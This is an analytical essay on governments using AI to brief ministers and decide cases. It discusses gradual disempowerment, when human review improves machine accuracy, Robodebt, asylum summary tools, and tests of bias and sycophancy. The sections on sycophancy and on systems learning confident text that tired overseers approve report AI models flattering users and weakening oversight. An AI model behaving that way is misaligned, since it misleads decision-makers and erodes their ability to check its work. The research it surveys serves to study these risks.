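*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) treats this kind of dependence as part of a much larger risk that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. States serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and carry out orders, and those people can object or refuse. If AI does more of this work, the second source of influence weakens, and voting may then count for less. The paper imagines a future in which politicians still formally decide but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. Each step towards that point could be a reasonable way to save money or keep up with another country.

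The desalination file shows how small handovers can add up. One LLM sorts the public's responses, another drafts the engineers' note, a third condenses it into a submission, and a special adviser asks a fourth to find weaknesses. When people did all this work, at least one of them had read the annex on leaks, and the minister might have been able to find that person. Now it is possible that nobody has read it, even though a person approves each stage.

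Those approvals may also get worse over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who must keep approving a system's work stop paying close attention, and long reliance on the system weakens the skills they need to catch its errors. If developers then train the system using approvals as a sign of success, it may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed text that tired people accept. This is a position paper about AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, so it applies to briefings only by analogy. The analogy is still worrying because a good ministerial brief is supposed to be confident and easy to skim.

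Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios such as that of Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would correct them. People organise, object and change course, so a society is unlikely to slide into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Bans on AI-written official documents and campaigners' requests for ministers' prompts are signs of such resistance. This is a good objection to the idea that the process can't be stopped, but it is weaker against the narrower worry about briefings, because people can't oppose what they don't notice, and a missing annex is easy to overlook.

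### Human advisers also filter

The main objection to this case is that human advisers also select and frame information, as they did in George Eustice's submissions with two senseless options. If selecting the facts amounts to taking the decision, then ministers have rarely taken their own decisions, and AI only changes who or what takes them. AlgorithmWatch concedes that bias and hidden influence have always been risks in government, but answers that new technology should reduce old risks instead of reproducing them. That is a sensible standard for buying software, but it doesn't answer the objection. Critics need to show that a machine filter is worse than a human one. Their usual reply is that ministers have many advisers and can question their motives, and that somebody can hold those advisers to account.

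Having many advisers helps when they want different things. A Treasury official, a special adviser and the coastal town's mayor will each leave something out, but probably not the same thing, so one person's note often includes what another's omits. This protection is already weak when a single team writes the only submission. An AI brief weakens it further if it replaces the other advisers' notes, or if the advisers all start using the same models. An adviser facing 50 submissions in a day might ask the department's chatbot to criticise a draft that the same chatbot wrote, and that criticism would hardly be independent.

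The comparison between officials' and LLMs' motives is more even than critics suggest. A minister can ask an official why the leaks are missing and judge the answer by what the official stands to gain. An LLM will also give a reason if asked, but that reason may have nothing to do with the cause. In the desalination case, the model never received the annex, so it has no information about why the leaks are missing. But officials can conceal their motives, and an LLM can be tested in a way no adviser would tolerate. Someone can submit the same request forty times, changing the minister's name or the order of the options, and see whether the answer changes. This makes an LLM's framing easier to study than a person's, if somebody keeps the prompts and runs the test.

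The clearest advantage of human advisers is accountability, because an official who expects to answer for a misleading brief has a reason to take care over it. But that official may have changed jobs long before the plant opens and its water turns out to cost £2.40. An official still answers for an AI draft, but may be able to explain much less about it. If they forwarded the summary without reading the file, they can say only that they didn't know the annex was there, while an official who had read the annex and left it out could defend the choice or admit a mistake.

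## The case for delegating some decisions openly

An official who forwards a summary unread puts their name to a decision but contributes very little judgement. Critics of AI briefings want that official to read more, while supporters of open delegation would remove the official from some kinds of decision. They argue that if a machine decides a certain kind of case better than people do, a reviewer will overturn more good decisions than bad ones. And if the reviewer approves almost everything unread, the public believes that a person judged the case when nobody did. So where the law allows it, they say, a government should admit that the machine decides, publish how often it gets things wrong and give people a way to appeal.

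Honesty alone gives little reason to choose open delegation, because a government could also be honest by making the check a real one. The choice depends on whether real checks improve decisions, and psychologists were studying a version of that question long before LLMs existed.

### Formulas and clinicians

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. A clinician can weigh the facts and form a judgement, or a clerk can put the same facts into a formula and read off the result. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the clinician.

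Later reviews supported this finding. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, covered 136 studies and found the formula "almost invariably equal to or superior" to informal judgement. In 2000 Grove, Zald and colleagues found in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In the rest, they were slightly better, equally accurate or worse. Where accuracy is equal, there is still a reason to use the formula if it costs less than a clinician's time.

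The usual explanation is that people collect information well but combine it badly. Meehl also saw the obvious objection that a formula can miss a decisive fact. It may give a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore that prediction. Human review exists to catch such exceptions, but it does harm if reviewers see exceptions where there are none.

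This research supports formulas that had been tested on cases with known outcomes. An LLM that recommends a desalination plant has no such record, and unlike a formula, it may change its answer when an official rewords the request. Meehl's result is therefore a reason to trust a tested system in the kind of case it was tested on, but little reason to trust machines in general.

### People and AI together

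Most of these studies compared clinicians with formulas, whereas an official with an AI recommendation is supposed to combine it with their own judgment. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a minister would.

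The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = +0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

The result varied with the task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination of human and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better (+0.19), although with only 34 results this could be chance. Drafting a briefing is a creation task, and approving a plant is a decision task. AI could therefore help the official who writes the submission and still leave the minister's approval less accurate than the AI's own recommendation.

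Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (+0.46), but where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same design for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the combination 69%. At identifying birds, the AI scored 73%, people 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. If so, rotating officials would make poor reviewers.

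However, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the experiments predate today's leading language models and mostly tested systems that sort items into categories. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappears in the studies from 2022 and 2023, which could have meant that people were learning to work with AI.

Newer evidence points the other way. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI. It includes 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People and AI together again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.35). Excluding the outlying experiments reduces that loss to −0.20. Only 171 of the results included the AI alone. AI agents did the searching, reading and extraction, and the researchers made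 small checks. The agreement with the earlier review, which people did by hand, makes a gross error less likely.

Both reviews also help the case for briefings, which only has to show that a minister does better with AI than without it.

### When a reviewer helps

For a yes-or-no decision with a right answer, the condition is simple enough to derive. Suppose that the machine is right with probability p. A reviewer overturns its correct advice at rate o and corrects its wrong advice at rate c. The final decision is right if the machine was right and the reviewer left it alone, which has probability p(1 − o), or if the machine was wrong and the reviewer corrected it, which has probability (1 − p)c. So:

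final accuracy = p(1 − o) + (1 − p)c

Without review, accuracy is p. Subtracting p from the formula leaves (1 − p)c − po, so review improves accuracy only if (1 − p)c is greater than po.

Suppose a machine decides 1,000 cases and gets 900 right (p = 0.90), and a human reviewer catches 30% of its mistakes (c = 0.30). The reviewer corrects 30 of the 100 wrong decisions. If they also overturn 5% of the correct ones (o = 0.05), they introduce 45 new errors, and accuracy falls to 0.885, lower than with no review. If they overturn only 2% (o = 0.02), they introduce 18, and accuracy rises to 0.912. Review improves accuracy only if the reviewer overturns less than about 3.3% of the correct decisions.

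The condition can also be written as c/o > p/(1 − p). If the machine is right 90% of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. If it is right 99% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely. As the machine improves, useful reviewers therefore become harder to find, even if reviewers' skills stay the same.

Two changes to the set-up favour review. First, some mistakes may do more harm than others, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person may be worth including if they prevent rare but very harmful errors. If each mistake the reviewer catches would have done ten times the damage of each one they introduce, catching 30 easily outweighs introducing 45. Second, the government can send the reviewer only the cases in which the machine is least reliable. Where it is right 60% of the time, a reviewer who catches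 30% of its errors can overturn up to 20% of its correct answers before doing more harm than good. The most plausible form of open delegation is therefore for the machine to decide the clear cases and people the doubtful ones. In their 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, though they treat that comparison as exploratory.

### Measured reviewers

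Real reviewers can fall well short of the break-even point. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high, and gave them advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. They chose the listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time, judged against the verdicts of three car experts. People who saw only the overall advice overturned 32.2% of the correct answers and 43.8% of the wrong ones. The formula gives 0.75 × 0.678 + 0.25 × 0.438, or 61.8%, matching the observed accuracy. Accepting all the advice would have given 75%.

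Mishra and colleagues then showed some participants separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications, each with an explanation. Accuracy rose to 66.9%, mainly because people agreed with the AI more. The extra detail didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad, since they overturned fewer correct answers (22.6%) and also fewer wrong ones (35.4%).

Other reviewers come closer to correcting as many errors as they introduce. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants rejected 18.4% of correct recommendations and 35.1% of incorrect ones, and were right 66.1% of the time overall. This implies that the AI was right in about two-thirds of cases, so the reviewers barely changed the overall accuracy.

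Neither experiment tested officials. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used novices. This would be a serious gap in the evidence if the users were surgeons, but a minister eleven weeks into the job is closer to a novice, though a minister can consult an engineer.

A government applying the formula would also have to measure o and c carefully. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures how often people accept advice they had first disagreed with. That is sensible for studying persuasion, but the formula covers every case, so these rates can't go straight into it. The rates also change with use. A reviewer may come to trust the system too much, grow tired of its warnings or learn where it fails. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that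 only 51 of 274 randomised trials had dealt with such changes.

Reviewers may do better if they find out how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the papers behind the 2024 review and found tentative evidence of better results in studies that gave people this feedback. A clerk who checks benefit claims could get this feedback within weeks, but a minister who approves a desalination plant will probably have left the department before the plant opens.

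Reviewers also need information that the machine lacked. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgements may share errors because they draw on the same sources, and that keeping a person "ceremonially" in the loop is not enough. A minister who checks an AI recommendation against an AI brief made from the same retrieved passages will almost never notice that the annex on leaks is missing, so c is close to zero for that mistake.

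### Decisions without a right answer

All of this assumes that the decision has a right answer, and many ministerial decisions don't. Two well-informed ministers could permanently disagree about whether the desalination plant's water is worth the harm to the seabed, and no later event would prove either of them wrong. Then p has no meaning, so nobody can show that the machine decides better.

Parts of the decision have factual answers. Engineers will eventually find out how often the plant runs and what its water costs, and a well-tested system might forecast both better than the department does. A minister could accept those forecasts and still make the choice between the seabed and the water supply. The forecasts can't be fully separated from that choice, since somebody must still decide how much risk of a shortage they should allow for, but delegating them leaves the minister a much smaller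 and more political question.

Even where an answer exists, a government may be unable to measure p. If the minister refuses the plant, nobody learns how often it would have run. Officials could test the system against past decisions instead, but that would measure how well it imitates earlier officials, including their mistakes. A figure measured this year may also no longer hold after the supplier updates the model.

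These limits leave a fairly narrow set of decisions to delegate openly. A government makes these decisions in large numbers, under settled rules, and can check the outcomes soon afterwards. Few of them reach a minister. Routine benefit calculations look like a good example, and Australia tried delegating one.

### Robodebt

From 2015 the Australian government compared benefit claims with tax records to find people who had been overpaid. The scheme, known as Robodebt, used no AI. When it had no better data, it spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, but benefits depended on what the person had actually earned in each fortnight.

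Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost their job, and truthfully reported no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaging their earnings over the whole year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have hidden that amount each fortnight while claiming. In such cases, the government demanded repayment unless the person could show otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before. Under the older process, staff had done more of the checking themselves.

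Such a system can look tolerably accurate on average even when all its mistakes fall on one group, in this case people with irregular work. A hundred officials working by hand would also make mistakes, but not all the same ones. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about A$720 million collected on some 470,000 debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

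Appeals did not stop the department from using averaging. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard individual cases ruled that averaging could not establish a debt. The department did not contest those rulings in court and kept using the method for everyone else. Because an appeal corrects only one decision, somebody must have the power to suspend all of them when the rule is faulty. A government that delegates openly would do better to have specialists thoroughly investigate a random sample of cases, and to commit in advance to halting the system if they find too many errors.

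Supporters of open delegation can fairly reply that Robodebt was not what they propose. The government had not established that the method was accurate, and it was not open even with its own ministers. The Royal Commission found that departmental lawyers had advised in 2014 that the plan would need a change in the law, but that the proposal to cabinet mentioned neither this nor the averaging. People wrote that proposal, and what they left out did more harm than any single debt calculation.

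### Albania's AI minister

Albania has made the best-known claim to have openly delegated decisions to a machine. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI assistant called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement. Diella had previously helped citizens use the government's website. Rama said that decisions on tenders would move to it step by step and that the process would become free of corruption.

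Legally, much less had changed. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, and the government did not explain at the launch how humans would oversee it. The public can see from the software's title that a machine is involved, but without published criteria, error rates and a route of appeal, a losing bidder still can't tell who or what rejected the bid. The same problem arises when an official signs a decision without reading it.

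Procurement also shows where people still influence a decision after handing it to a machine. Whether a bid is complete and which valid bid is cheapest are questions with right answers, and a machine might well answer them more reliably than an official with a relative in the industry. But a person still writes the specification, and if they tailor it to one company, that company will win the contract even if the machine scores every bid perfectly.

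## How accurate and even-handed AI briefs are when tested

Judging a brief is harder than checking whether a machine has picked the cheapest valid bid, because two competent officials would write different briefs from the same file and both could be good. Some researchers ask experienced readers to score AI and human briefs without telling them which is which. Others set questions about a long document and compare the answers of people with and without AI help. The most thorough method is to check every summary against its source, but that takes up much of the time the summary saves.

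Readers who see only the brief, as a minister would, can judge whether it is clear and useful but will miss omissions. A low score from these readers is therefore stronger evidence than a high one.

### Early tests against human writers

Safaei and Longo's *The End of the Policy Analyst?* reports the earliest of these tests, which compared briefing notes written by software alone, by people alone, and by software with a person editing the result. Two panels of retired senior public servants judged the notes, and only one panel knew that software was involved. Safaei and Longo concluded that the tools of the time could not write useful policy briefings on their own, though the panels' comments suggested that automatic notes might supplement an analyst's work.

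Retired officials are good judges of briefing notes, and using a panel that didn't know about the software was a sensible guard against prejudice. But the finding is out of date. Safaei and Longo themselves expected the notes to improve greatly as the technology developed and gained access to earlier briefings.

An Australian test in 2024 also went badly for AI. Amazon Web Services ran it for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets. Johnson (2024) reports in *Government test shows humans far outperforming AI* that the task was to summarise public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms, picking out references to ASIC and explaining what they meant. The model, Meta's Llama2-70B from 2023, could take in only about 3,000 words at a time. ASIC staff worked from the same instructions.

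The staff's summaries scored 61 out of 75 and the model's scored 35, with lower marks on every criterion. ASIC's assessors, who didn't know that AI had written any of the summaries, found wrong information, missing nuance and misplaced emphasis in the model's. They thought such summaries could create more work, because somebody would have to check the facts and the original submission sometimes presented the information better.

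This score is obsolete as a measure of what AI can do. Amazon warned at the time that it had tested one model at one moment, and that several promising models had come out during the test. Its observation about the task is still useful. Summarising a document involves several jobs, and the model did some of them well and others badly. A department deciding which jobs to give it could not learn which were which from a single overall score.

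The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began inside the Cabinet Office, tested AI on a longer piece of work in 2024. According to PublicTechnology, a news site that covers government IT, two British departments commissioned it to write two rapid reviews of the evidence on how the spread of technology affects growth and productivity. People wrote one without AI, and researchers used Claude 2, ChatGPT 4 and two tools for searching academic papers to produce the other.

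| Stage | People only (hours) | With AI (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning and synthesis | 55.5 | 34.5 |
| Selecting studies | 10 | 14 |
| Analysis | 34 | 15 |
| Revision | 18.25 | 27.5 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

(The stages with AI add up to 91 hours, presumably because of rounding.)

AI saved about 36 hours before revision. Revision reduced that saving by a quarter, because the departments thought the human first draft was stronger and the AI-assisted one needed more changes.

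The human review cited 20 sources and the AI-assisted review 22, but only four appeared in both. The Behavioural Insights Team judged the sources in both reviews to be credible, so a minister who read only one review, whether the human or the AI-assisted one, would have missed more than 40% of the credible sources that the two found. Two of the three conclusions in each review were still similar, so leaving out a source doesn't always change the message. This was one pair of reviews on one topic, using models that suppliers have since replaced several times, and the figures for hours in particular are unlikely to hold today.

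### A randomised trial at a central bank

*Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 143 staff of the Central Bank of Ireland, about 7% of its workforce. Its setting was closer to that of a new minister reading a file. Participants chose a documents task or a data task and took a short test without AI. The researchers then gave a random group a tool built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

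In the documents task, participants answered questions about an insurance company's report on its finances and solvency. They needed no background in insurance and received a list of definitions. Two graders marked each answer without knowing who had used AI. The AI group averaged 2.21, 17% higher than the 1.89 averaged by the group without AI. The AI group also reported taking 33 minutes on average, 34% less than the 50 minutes reported by the other group. After Fitzpatrick and colleagues adjusted for participants' backgrounds and their scores on the first test, the gain in quality shrank to about 12%. Two other statistical methods gave larger estimates.

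Weaker readers seem to have gained most, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use AI to brief newcomers. With AI, staff who scored in the bottom half on the first test averaged 2.12, close to the top half's 2.28. Some of that catching up would have happened anyway, since people who do badly on one test tend to do less badly on the next, but the published averages allow a rough correction. The top half averaged 2.05 without AI, so if the halves were about equal in size, the bottom half must have averaged about 1.73 without it. AI would then have added about 0.4 points for the weaker readers and 0.2 for the stronger ones.

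The results for individual questions are less encouraging. The AI group did well when the answer was in one section of the report, but worse when a good answer had to draw on the whole document. The desalination brief similarly missed points from elsewhere in the file. A minister's hardest questions often require information from several parts of a file, because the cost, the risks and the alternatives are usually covered separately.

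AI lowered the quality of participants' data analysis by 12% and did not make them faster. Working with a large insurance dataset, those with the AI tool scored 32.3 out of 40, compared with 36.5 for colleagues who used a spreadsheet. Models have improved at data analysis since GPT-4o, so this is the trial result most likely to be out of date, but it still applies to any department still using a tool of that generation.

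### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, appears to have kept such a tool. It decides asylum claims largely on the basis of interviews, and a wrong refusal can send someone back to persecution. Interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and the department's Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses an LLM to condense them for caseworkers. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises the department's information about conditions in the claimant's country. Caseworkers know far more about their subject than a new minister does about desalination, but they too have little time to read a long record and are given a machine-written summary of it.

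The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials of the summarisation tool in 2024. Sixty caseworkers used the tool in the first trial and 45 in the second, and another 15 in each trial worked without it. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker could see it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete.

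Caseworkers who used the remaining summaries spent 23 fewer minutes per case on transcripts. Quality reviewers checked a sample of decisions from both groups and upheld a similar proportion from each. The Home Office concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions.

That conclusion covers only summaries that had passed a specialist's check. No caseworker received any of the bad 9%, so the trial can't show how caseworkers would have handled them. The trial was also small. If the specialists had let the bad summaries through and one in five had led to a wrong decision, the error rate would have risen by 1.8 percentage points, too little to detect with a comparison group of 95 cases.

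In a survey after the first trial, 77% of the 26 caseworkers who responded said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information, and 23%, about six people, were not fully confident in it. The designers had left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search 50 pages for its source.

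In April 2026 a minister told Parliament that the tool was not yet in operational use and repeated the pilot's figures of 9% and 23%, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the answer, *Asylum*. Later that month an MP asked how the department would keep incomplete or inaccurate summaries from reaching caseworkers. The minister, Norris (2026), replied in *Asylum* that the design followed the "Human in the Loop" principle and that nobody could use the tool to decide a claim. Having a person decide the claim does not ensure that the summary is accurate.

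Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, says all asylum caseworkers got the tool that same month. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which the group published on 12 October 2026, draws on ministers' answers and letters and on freedom of information responses. It reports that Home Office experts checked 0.3% of the summaries the tool produced between April and July, and found a higher error rate than in the pilot. In a newsletter post, *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) reports that 45 of the 203 checked summaries failed, or 22%.

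If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the true failure rate is probably within about six percentage points of 22%, even though only a small share of the tool's summaries was checked. The result still calls for caution because, according to Illingworth, the Home Office has not published the marking form, so outsiders can't tell whether a "failed" summary left out a date or an account of torture. The checkers may also have been stricter than those in the pilot, so the tool may not have got worse.

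Checking 0.3% of summaries can measure how often the tool fails, but it can't protect individual claimants. In the pilot, specialists caught bad summaries before caseworkers saw them. If they check only three in every 1,000, and 22% of all summaries would fail, then about 220 of those 1,000 are faulty and the specialists can expect to find fewer than one of them. Even at the pilot's rate of 9%, about 90 would be faulty. Open Rights Group goes further and says there is no quality assurance for the summaries at all, which is hard to reconcile with its own figures for spot checks.

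The department's defence is that a faulty summary doesn't have to lead to a faulty decision. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that a spokesperson told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools "cannot be used in isolation". The spokesperson added that the department regularly monitors the tools' performance and has committed to publishing updated evaluations.

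The strength of this defence depends on how much of the transcript caseworkers still read. Illingworth writes that the decision-maker reads the summary, while the Home Office says the summary replaces no stage of the process. The pilot did not directly measure how much of the transcript caseworkers read. The 23-minute saving suggests that they spend less time on it, though some of the saving could come from returning more quickly to a case they had already read.

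Claimants know what they said, so they would be well placed to spot an omission. Illingworth notes that they can correct the interview record but can't see the summary, and Open Rights Group says nobody tells them AI is involved. Outsiders have little information either. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner, who rules on freedom of information disputes, decided that the Home Office could withhold information about its evaluation of the pilots (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny, the independent inspector of borders and immigration found last year that one tool's "effectiveness and reliability were varied", and may now inspect the tools.

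Open Rights Group identifies the model behind both tools as GPT-4o, though Illingworth says no published government document names it. If that is right, results from 2024 are still relevant because claimants' interviews go through the older model, even though a newer one might make far fewer mistakes.

### Newer models

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, tested widely used chatbots in the summer of 2026. It put the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report. The chatbots were generally right and resisted entrenched misinformation. Their mistakes tended to involve figures and facts that had changed.

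On 4 August, for example, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total of 14,526 up to 1 August. The arithmetic was correct, but the answer included arrivals on 1 August. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, two months after Andy Burnham had replaced him. Some answers gave a weekly rate of support for asylum seekers that had been out of date since June 2025. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, said the chatbots used the same confident tone whether or not an answer was current.

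These errors matter most when an official asks a chatbot a question without giving it a file. A briefing tool that works from the department's documents should avoid some of them if those documents are up to date. Short public questions are also a poor substitute for a ministerial file, and no official used the answers to make a decision. None of these tests gave a 2026 frontier model a real file and compared its brief with an official's, so they don't show how accurate a brief from the best current models would be.

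### How accurate sentences add up to a slanted brief

A brief can pass every factual check and still favour one side. The simplest way is through omission, but a brief can also over-generalise by stating a finding more broadly than its source does. Suppose the file says that repairs cut leakage by a fifth in two towns with modern pipes, and the brief says only that repairs cut leakage by a fifth. Every word comes from the file, but the minister may expect the same result in a city with Victorian mains.

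Qualifications like "in two towns with modern pipes" are tempting to cut when a text has to be short. AlgorithmWatch mentions research in which chatbots made more errors when asked to be more concise. Better software can reduce this risk but probably can't remove it, because briefs have to be short.

Omissions slant a brief only if they mostly favour the same side. In the desalination brief, leaving out the condition made the plant look cheap, and leaving out the annex made it look necessary. The software had no bias towards desalination, but someone who read only that brief couldn't tell whether the slant was an accident or part of a consistent bias. To find out, testers have to send a model many requests that differ in only one detail.

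### Changing the audience or the source

AlgorithmWatch sent requests of this kind automatically, then used LLMs and people to assess the answers. The two German politicians' offices that received opposite verdicts on AI regulation had both said they wanted to be evidence-based and to acknowledge uncertainties. In this case, that wording did not prevent a slanted answer, though officials might expect it to.

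Another test changed only the supposed source of an argument. AlgorithmWatch asked a model to rate, from 0 to 1, a paragraph urging Switzerland to reconsider nuclear power. The rating was 0.78 when the request attributed the paragraph to an economics institute at ETH Zurich, a leading Swiss university. It fell to 0.58 when the request attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power, and the model called the position "highly implausible" for that organisation.

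AlgorithmWatch calls this pattern "coherence bias" and points out that many people would do the opposite, finding an argument more credible if it had persuaded a likely opponent. Some suspicion is justified, because a quotation that contradicts its supposed author's whole record may be a mistake. But a careful official would check the quotation rather than conclude that the argument was weaker. In the desalination case, an environmental group's unexpected support for the plant would be among the most useful things a minister could hear about, but a model with this bias might give it less weight than a routine endorsement from the construction industry.

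AlgorithmWatch presents these examples as illustrations of what can happen, so they can't be used to estimate how often real briefs are slanted. The chatbot's answer sometimes included a note that the request was steering it towards a conclusion. The examples show that an official can't always predict which detail of a request will affect the answer, which is why AlgorithmWatch supports trying several wordings of the same question.

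### Different models, same document

The choice of supplier can also change what a brief emphasises. In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same policy texts and detailed checklist. They measured how much weight each model put on five themes: national security, safety and security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and economic resilience. They ran the test on 91 texts, then repeated it on another 883.

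One text was a Biden-era rule on which countries could access the most powerful American AI systems. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all described it as a national security document when asked simply what it was about. With the checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified its cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audits, while Grok still treated it mainly as an export control.

The same difference appeared across the whole set. Grok typically put more than 70% of the weight on a single theme, and more than 80% in over a third of cases. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to identify several aims in a policy. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi, gave results more like Grok's.

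A brief can also mislead by finding too many themes, such as by listing five purposes for a bill that has only one. The checklist drew on expert advice, which is some reason to think the extra themes were really there. Carvão and colleagues can't say whether the differences come from training, product settings or something else, and they warn that an update could narrow or widen them. To learn what a department's tool tends to miss, an official would have to test the version in use and retest it after each update.

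This finding casts some doubt on the worry that every department will receive the same advice because the models are so similar. Spiro found that three models made strongly correlated forecasting errors, but the models Carvão and colleagues tested interpreted the same policy differently. The type of question may be part of the explanation, because the models gave similar answers when asked what the rule was about and different ones when asked for a detailed analysis. A private office that asks for a quick summary may therefore get much the same text from any supplier and never learn that a more detailed request would have revealed the audits.

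### Chatbots that favour the user's view

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adjust its answer to what the user seems to want. It could be a serious problem for ministers, who often already hold a view that their party shares. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether sycophancy actually distorts decisions, using a sample of 1,510 American adults in March 2026.

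Each participant made ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30. Some had correct answers, such as estimating a tax bill. Others depended on values, such as whether to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Participants said which way they were leaning on each decision, then made some final choices alone and others after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot ran on either GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, and the opening message included the person's leaning.

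The chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, and on average it gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. It also tended to agree with users and flatter them.

Even so, talking to the chatbot made people's choices less extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann measured polarisation as the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned one way and people who had leaned the other. The chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations. Accuracy on questions with correct answers rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Both effects are small. Of 249 specialist researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

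The likely reason is that even a biased list can contain something new. Someone who leans towards building the plant has probably thought of most of the arguments for it already. If a chatbot gives them five arguments for and three against, they may learn little from the five but still find a point they had never considered among the three.

Sycophancy still did some harm. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a version instructed to help users feel confident in the option they already leaned towards. It was 59 percentage points more likely to raise a supporting argument, and the moderating effect largely disappeared. Even so, choices were not measurably more polarised than with no chatbot. Users found this version less useful and less enjoyable, which gives suppliers some reason not to sell it. The ordinary version was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models the researchers tested.

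This is good evidence that a flattering chatbot need not entrench its user's views, but it is weaker evidence about ministers. The participants had a few dollars at stake, had no manifesto to defend and could change their minds unnoticed. A minister who has already promised the plant in a speech may use the five supporting arguments in the next speech and ignore the other three. Conlon and Schwardmann do cite a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues on four highly polarised political issues, in which standard models had no effect on people's attitudes but some explicitly sycophantic ones did.

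Because of the moderating effect, two ministers with opposite views may move closer together after each consults a chatbot. This helps when one of them had the facts wrong. But when they disagree about how much to value the seabed, both may have drifted towards the considerations the model tends to mention, and the cabinet may lose a debate it needed to have.

The experiment compared getting advice from a chatbot with getting none, but a minister normally has officials and special advisers, some of whom also tend to say what the minister wants to hear. To choose between a chatbot and these advisers, a department would need to know which is more likely to mention the leaking mains to a minister who has already decided to build the plant.

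## Whether officials defer to machine advice

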